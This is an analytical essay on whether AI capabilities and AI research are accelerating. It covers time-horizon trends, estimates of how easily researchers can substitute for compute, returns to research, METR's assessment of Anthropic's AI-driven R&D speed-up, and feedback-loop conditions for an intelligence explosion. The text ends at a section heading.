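Over a few years, a single change of slope looks almost the same as steady acceleration. The table shows two invented records that both start with a time horizon of 2 minutes. In the middle column, the horizon doubles every seven months in the first year and every four months after that. In the last column, growth accelerates every year, with 1.9 doublings in the first year, 2.6 in the second, 3.3 in the third and so on.

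| End of year | One change of slope | Steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 2 | 52 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 3 | 7.0 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 4 | 56 hours | 119 hours |
| 5 | 448 hours | 3,089 hours |

In the first three years, the two records never differ by more than 16%. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimated horizon to more than double it, so we couldn't tell the records apart with measurements that imprecise. They differ by a factor of two after four years, which a wide interval could still hide, and by a factor of seven after five years.

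Later doubling times can distinguish the two explanations, because they would keep falling only under steady acceleration. METR would need a few years of models released after 2024 and enough long tasks with measured human times. New models that don't reason at length would also help Epoch AI identify the cause. If they kept improving at the old, slower rate, the reasoning method would be the likely cause, but if their progress sped up too, the cause would have to be broader.

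### Claude Mythos Preview and the public data

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Some readers took this as the start of a new acceleration.

Todd considers four explanations. The first is that the result is a fluke or that Anthropic caught up after lagging behind. The second is that Anthropic made an unusually large jump in training compute, which brought later progress forward. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. The third is that models are learning general skills for long tasks, and the fourth is that AI is making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two most plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

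The public index is closer to the older trend. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 points, and Todd has heard that this is slightly too high. A line that starts from GPT-5's 150 points and rises 15 points a year reaches 160 in April 2026 and 166 in September. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, released five months apart, were each about one point above the line. If Mythos had begun a much faster trend across the industry, the gap should have widened.

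Data from later in the year allow for a modest acceleration. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported that its own version of the index had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

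Based on Anthropic's index, Todd had expected Mythos to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, and he called METR's result a key thing to watch. METR tested an early version of Mythos. Naam later gave METR's estimate as three hours, though a chart in his November essay shows four. Opus 4.6's horizon was about one hour. A horizon that doubles every four months grows only 1.4x in two months, so Mythos was well ahead of that pace, though short of Todd's six hours. Part of the gain may have been a return to the trend, because Todd thought Opus 4.6 was on the 80% trend line or slightly below it.

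Many people expect time horizons to eventually grow super-exponentially, because they think a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks has most of the skills it needs for work that takes months. A commenter on Todd's essay disagreed, pointing out that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a large project for years.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can make a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR has estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam replies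 that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Both could be right, because one company can speed up without moving the best public score away from its trend.

### Longer tasks outside the benchmarks

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly cover programming and mathematics. Progress is harder to see where success depends on judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. However, a test that every model fails can't show how quickly the models are improving.

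Naam uses data on work inside AI companies to estimate that AI agents complete 80% of research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI can do at work. The gap alone doesn't show whether progress has sped up, because dividing every horizon by 33 leaves the doubling time unchanged.

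Naam therefore also compares growth rates, and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. For longer tasks, however, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks lasting two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks lasting four to eight hours.

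In October, agents did better on the longer group than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length at which they succeeded about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with slow growth in the task length for 80% success if success now falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, which could account for some of the change.

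## AI laboratories: can researchers replace computing?

Leading AI laboratories add staff and computing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how well one can replace the other. If researchers can largely replace computing, a sudden supply of AI researchers would speed up progress even without new chips. Otherwise, the number of chips would limit progress however many researchers there were. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from laboratory data. They estimated that researchers can largely replace computing if research needs only computing in general, but not if it needs experiments close to the size of the largest models.

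### Doubling the staff but not the machines

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff and buys no new machines. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The standard formula combines computing K and research labour L into research effort R:

R = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so √(K·L) replaces it there. The weights of one half are only an example. The table shows how much research effort grows if both inputs start at 1 and computing stays fixed.

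| Staff grows | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.40x | 1.41x | 1.46x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 10x | 32x | 266x |
| Without limit | 2x | 32x | no limit | no limit |

The effect of adding researchers without adding computing depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is zero, the new researchers add nothing. If it is between zero and one, they help only up to a limit, because researchers end up waiting for machines. If it is exactly one, more researchers always help, but with steeply diminishing returns. If it is above one, researchers can do much of what the missing machines would have done.

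A doubling gives nearly the same result in every column, so a laboratory that hires at a normal rate learns little about its own σ. The results differ substantially between columns only when one input grows far more than the other, as would happen if AI systems began to do the researchers' work.

Whitfill and Wu work out what σ means for an intelligence explosion in software alone. They assume that AI systems can do everything human researchers do and that the stock of chips is fixed. In terms of the idea production function, the conditions for hyperbolic growth are:

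- If σ is above one, λ has to exceed β, the same threshold as when computing plays no part.
- If σ equals one, λ multiplied by the weight of labour has to exceed β.
- If σ is below one, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find.

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

### Staff, chips and experiments

Estimates of staff growth at the leading laboratories are mostly between 2x and 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites 2.3x for OpenAI and about 2.4x across AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A forum essay, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, finds 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's counts, which rely on media reports, it gets 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic. Early in the boom, Anthropic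 grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year, according to The Information.

Headcount includes people who do no research, and their share may be rising. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Openings may not reflect the mix of existing staff, but if Anthropic's whole staff had shifted in the same way, headcount growth of 2.4x would mean growth of only 2x in staff outside sales and related jobs.

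Spending on computing has grown faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in this spending at about 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

AI laboratories use most of their development computing to search for better models, not for the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of that spending. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

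The 9.6% is a rough figure. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of the research costs over. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

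Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Denain and Wu used the documents that the companies published when they went public, and estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on development computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments use chips less fully.

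### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from the way laboratories responded to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to salaries, and a laboratory that wants to do research at the lowest cost should shift towards whatever has become cheaper. The easier the replacement, the larger the shift. In slightly different letters, their equation is

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

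Here w is the cost of an employee and p is the price of a unit of computing. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold while salaries stay the same. At σ = 1, the laboratory would use ten times as much computing per researcher, and computing's share of the budget would stay the same. At σ = 0.5, it would use only 3.2 times as much, and computing's share would fall.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. These years add up to 25 observations, but Whitfill and Wu report 27 for their regressions. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include all staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the other firms and years. The price of computing is the hourly rent of the chips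 each firm probably had, divided by the number of operations those chips can perform in an hour.

Computing for research was the hardest input to measure. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for every firm and every year.

The equation gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and computing replace each other easily. Laboratories increased their computing per employee by more than the fall in its price would justify at σ = 1. But they may have done so for another reason. As the largest models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow too. In that case the relevant input is not K but the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

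E = x · K/T

T is the training compute of the laboratory's own models, and x depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that more researchers would be of little use without more large experiments. The estimate is so low because laboratories kept paying for these experiments even as each one became far more expensive relative to salaries.

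Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, computing | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
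| Wage changes predicted from local salaries | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates the agreement in the middle column. There, a different way of calculating computing prices brings σ below one, and the data from 2020 on can't rule out a value of one. The last column is more consistent, but partly because of how Whitfill and Wu built the data. They set K at a third of T, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and the model's near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) means little. The same assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant unless x changes. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

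Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending shows how uncertain the ratio is. If final runs took only a tenth of development computing, research used about nine times as much as those runs, not a third as much. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if it grew or shrank from year to year. Nobody has comparable figures for the years before 2024.

Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for the version with near-frontier experiments. If raw computing were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. But the data for the simpler version are better.

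More data of this kind might not settle the question. In all four firms, computing got cheaper, models got larger and staff grew, so one rarely changed without the others. The same problem made the effect of computing on chess ratings hard to estimate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This could separate the effect of computing from that of other factors, but testing whether the discoveries work in the largest models would take as much computing as a frontier training run.

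### Has software improved faster than research effort?

The thresholds also depend on λ and β, whose ratio is the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated this ratio for AI software in Forethought's 2025 study. They define it as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles.

To measure progress in software, they collected estimates of how long it took for the computing needed for a given result to halve. It took about 15 months in image recognition, 4 to 6 months in translation and 8 months in training language models. The price of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though that partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months.

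They mostly measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field, as in Erdil and colleagues' estimate that returns are 1.4 for computer vision. They also made a rough comparison for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7%, which gives returns of about 4.

Eth and Davidson then used their judgement to raise the estimates. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better ways of using a trained model, and efficiency figures miss new abilities. Accounting for each of these might double the estimated returns. Their best guess became 1 to 4, mostly above the threshold for hyperbolic growth. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing, because past software progress may have relied on increasing computing power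 for experiments. That range doesn't settle the question, and it reflects what they find plausible rather than a statistical interval.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's computing grew 3.7x a year, its staff grew 2.3x and training efficiency grew 3x. Computing took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they give it a weight of two thirds when they combine it with staff to measure research effort. By that measure, research effort grew about 3.2x a year, which implies returns of 0.96. Counting only staff would give returns of 1.3.

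If computing is fixed, only labour can grow. When σ equals one, Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply the returns by labour's weight of one third. The last column of the table shows their estimates after this adjustment. Tadepalli reports the figures based on published papers.

| Estimate | Research effort counted | Returns (range) | Returns with fixed computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Mostly researchers, adjusted by judgement | 1–4 | 0.5–2 |
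| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | not estimated |

The OpenAI figure stays below one under quite different assumptions. If efficiency had grown 10x a year instead of 3x, the returns with fixed computing would be about 0.7. If computing had a weight of only 0.2, the value that Douglas and Verstyuk took from payroll data, the returns would be 0.9. But σ is set to one in all these calculations. With a σ well above one, fixed computing would eventually stop reducing the returns.

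The estimates may also be too low because they are based on OpenAI's staff and machines and leave out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated returns.

Tadepalli's 2026 estimate uses a different measure of progress. Since AIs that do research need computing to run, he gives most weight to the efficiency of running a model on a fixed task, and adds figures for training. His pooled rate of progress is about 2.5x a year, barely faster than staff growth. His model leaves out computing for experiments, so his estimate of 1.07 is for the case where experiments never hold the AIs up.

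Progress could still be fast at first if returns are below one. In one of Forethought's examples, returns are 0.7 and AI systems take over all the research when software is doubling every month. Each doubling then takes longer than the last (the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days), but software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

### The case for a computing bottleneck

Computing could be a bottleneck because researchers can't tell from theory alone which changes to a model will help, so they have to run tests that use computing. Better planning can avoid wasted tests, but once AI systems have planned as well as possible, adding more systems won't help. If ideas also get harder to find, each improvement takes more tests than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

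According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth usually set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily machines replace labour in the wider economy. With equal weights on labour and computing, unlimited research labour could then speed up progress only two- to fourfold. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, shows that a σ of 0.83 would raise the ceiling to about 30-fold. The ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so at σ = 0.9 it would be 512-fold. Because the ceiling is so sensitive to σ, an estimate taken from the wider economy is too imprecise to predict it.

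The formula treats researchers and computing alike, so a low ceiling would apply to both. At σ = 0.5, unlimited computing could at most double the pace of a laboratory with a fixed staff. The largest training runs have grown about a billionfold since AlexNet, far more than any research staff. Extra computing should therefore have become almost worthless long ago, yet laboratories spend most of their research budgets on it.

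The objection is much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments. The number of such experiments has not grown close to a billionfold, because models have grown along with computing power. A low σ between researchers and near-frontier experiments is therefore compatible with the high demand for chips.

Some critics also doubt a hard cap because a laboratory whose researchers thought ten times more slowly would surely make much less progress, so it would be odd if faster or better researchers stopped helping at exactly today's level. This is less odd than it seems. A sensible laboratory that needs both researchers and computing buys them in balance, so it will normally be close to the point where more of only one brings little. But this balance concerns the number of researchers, not their ability. Far more capable researchers might need fewer experiments for each discovery, and laboratories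 can't hire such people at any salary, so hiring data contain no evidence about them.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought argues that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips by improving software so that experiments need less computing power. If a laptop were enough to train a model as capable as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that kind.

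The effect on the threshold could be large. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research double, so neither limits the other, and the condition for hyperbolic growth is again λ > β, even if σ is below one. This result holds only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. If they use every saving to build a larger model, each experiment needs more computing, and the chips can run only as many experiments as before.

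AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. They could find errors in the code before a run starts, stop the run once the result is clear, and compare the result with all the laboratory's earlier experiments. They might concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. Forethought expects these workarounds to be less productive than the research they replace, which is one reason its estimate is lower when hardware is fixed.

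Experiments also take time. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual equation lets progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join at once, but even an unlimited number would have to wait for results. Forethought replies that efficiency gains can shorten training as well as enlarge models. A 30-fold gain could cut a run's length to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

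Small experiments would help most if their results held for large models. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known design will perform is easier than discovering a new one. Josephson (2025), describing his University of Chicago team's research in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to be those that take the most computing to find and test. That fits the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, whose difference was modest in small models.

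The dispute is about x, the term in Whitfill and Wu's equation for the gain from learning through smaller experiments. A constant x has no effect on the conditions for an explosion, however large it is. If AI systems got better at drawing conclusions from small runs, x would rise and the same chips would provide more useful experiments. If x rose in step with software efficiency, the threshold would again be λ > β. But x could not keep rising if some problems show up only in large models.

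## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: AI joins the research workforce

Estimates based on laboratory budgets treat researchers as people and chips as their equipment. This distinction is less clear when AI systems do research, because a company can use the same chips to run experiments or to run more AI researchers. METR studied the effect inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. But a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain further acceleration, and two published estimates put this loop below that threshold.

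### How much of the research AI does

Running a trained model is called inference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also describes heavy use of AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products and internal systems. Naam describes an Anthropic chart in which AI models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research and development tasks but complete none entirely on their own.

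Anthropic's staff gave METR a similar account, saying that AI advances research mainly by helping people, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. So far, AI makes each researcher more productive but doesn't replace people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a later stage, in which AI labour adds to human labour and eventually dwarfs it.

### Twice the earlier pace

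The main evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

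The data covered models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next table shows how much faster the index has grown since October 2025 than it did before, along with METR's overall judgement. The 1.7x figure comes from Anthropic's technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

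| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9x |
| Anthropic's index, Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* cites METR's finding that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

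Because the index is logarithmic, a 1.9-fold rise in points per year implies a much larger rise in the growth rate of the underlying quantities. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15x a year, with training compute growing 5x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. If each point on the index takes the same percentage increase in effective compute, then gaining points 1.9 times as fast means effective compute grows about 170x a year.

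The result for all developers is much lower. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its own record is the better guide to the acceleration.

Two other features of the measurement could make the acceleration look larger than it was. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on those. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If it was a fifth below its normal rate, the true acceleration is 1.5x instead of 1.9x.

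*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had roughly doubled. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Why progress sped up

METR had Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so faster compute growth probably does not explain the result.

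If so, better algorithms and data had to provide all of the acceleration. In the example above, effective compute grows 170x a year while training compute still grows 5x. Algorithmic efficiency would then have to grow 34x a year instead of 3x, which is 3.2 times the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If the earlier pace was 10x a year, the higher estimate, it would have to rise 2.5-fold on the same scale. Such rapid gains may be real, or an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress.

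Hiring is unlikely to explain a change this large. In the idea production function with λ = 1, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes at least three times the research effort implied by the earlier trend. If people were the only input, Anthropic would have needed three times as many researchers as it would have had at its old growth rate, and even more if λ were below one.

Better data and research breakthroughs are harder to rule out. One important discovery can speed up progress for a year or more, as the reasoning method probably did in 2024. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then.

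METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, with hiring, data and breakthroughs together accounting for the other 20%. If the pace has doubled, this means it would be 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. METR considers the 80/20 split very uncertain. The split is also hard to define, because when a researcher uses AI to find a better training method, the gain is both a breakthrough and a contribution from AI.

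### Redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have ended the disagreement.

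Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could show competitors how to go faster. He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

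Anthropic's own estimates had already come close to METR's. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

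This factor of 2 compares research with AI to the same research without it, while the doubled pace of the index compares progress in 2026 with progress in 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that early help was substantial, AI's full contribution is larger than the change since October 2025.

In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

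### How much AI helps a researcher

METR's figure is for a whole company, but most other evidence concerns individual researchers and programmers. Economists call the gain in their productivity "uplift". The table combines results that Cunningham and colleagues collected with polls that The Indian Express reports.

| Measure | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study of experienced programmers using AI | early 2025 | less productive with AI |
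| METR's survey of technical workers | early 2026 | 1.4–2x |
| Anthropic researchers on Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 4x |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | about 8x |
| Anthropic staff polls on Claude Mythos 5 | a few months before the next poll | about 6x |
| Anthropic staff polls on the newest internal model | October 2026 | about 12x |

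These results point to growing uplift, but its size is hard to judge. The number of lines of code is a poor measure of their value, especially if AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. In the surveys, people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR gives little weight to the staff polls, which Anthropic ran informally on its internal messaging system. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions (METR, 2026). It also cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Even so, METR wrote in a note that an uplift of more than 2x for Anthropic's researchers is plausible.

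A large productivity uplift for individual researchers can produce a much smaller increase in a company's total research effort. Suppose people have a weight of one third in research and computing has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI. If every researcher becomes 12 times as productive and the amount of computing stays the same, total research effort rises by a factor of the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. If every researcher becomes 4 times as productive, it rises by a factor of about 1.6.

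Coding uplift is also weak evidence of better judgement, which researchers need to choose experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made a better research decision than people did 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether this help could make acceleration self-sustaining by tracing its effects through a feedback loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms.

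In slightly different letters from theirs, let c be the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and r the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. If people and computing stay constant, research effort R is proportional to A^(rc), where A is algorithmic efficiency. Apart from a constant, the idea production function then gives

g_A = A^(λrc − β)

The growth rate of A rises as A grows if λrc is greater than β, which means

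(λ/β) · r · c > 1

The strength of the loop is the product of three terms: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. In the simple case where the technology supplied all of its own research effort, R was proportional to A, so rc was one and the condition was λ > β.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency, researchers and compute for experiments have each grown about 3x a year. For the third term, they use the finding that the ECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal increase in compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

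With returns of one, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep the growth rate constant. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by nearly 17% (about 15% in logarithmic terms). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research nearly 17% more productive.

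To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from none to 4x over those 16 points, each point raised research productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. That would give the loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what is needed.

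They think the 4x is very likely too high, so they use it to show that even a generous estimate falls short. But the result also depends on the returns to research. The table shows the strength of the loop at different levels of uplift, with algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year and with the higher estimate of 10x, which raises the returns from 1 to 2.1.

| Gain in total research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength if efficiency grows 3x a year | Strength if efficiency grows 10x a year |
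|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1.6x | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2x | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. It pairs the high estimate of algorithmic progress with researchers' self-reported uplift.

The returns may now be lower than one if AI labour has made research effort grow faster than 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues leave out AI labour because nobody has published its share of research spending. The third term is also uncertain. Better algorithms on a fixed amount of training compute may add less than 4.5 points per doubling if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the best algorithms save much more compute in large models than in small ones.

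The gain per point is also unlikely to be constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average gain over 16 points can therefore be below the threshold even if the gains from the latest points are close to it.

### Money, easy tasks and growth spurts

The loop above runs only through research, but better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add two loops to the condition to include this. In one, revenue pays for training compute and data, and in the other, it pays for the computing that researchers use. The strengths of all three loops then have to add up to more than one, so the research loop can be weaker than it would need to be on its own. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

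Other parts of their model explain how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to almost nothing, total compute would fall only by half, and further progress would depend on the process that AI isn't good at improving. Similarly, software that uses chips at 50% of their top speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts.

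AI progress may also accelerate in only a narrow range of skills. The research loop needs only the skills that help find better algorithms, and many of these produce results that a program can check. Such skills could improve faster and faster while abilities that are harder to check kept improving at their old pace. METR's finding about well-specified tasks is compatible with this kind of acceleration.

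### Naam's weaker loop

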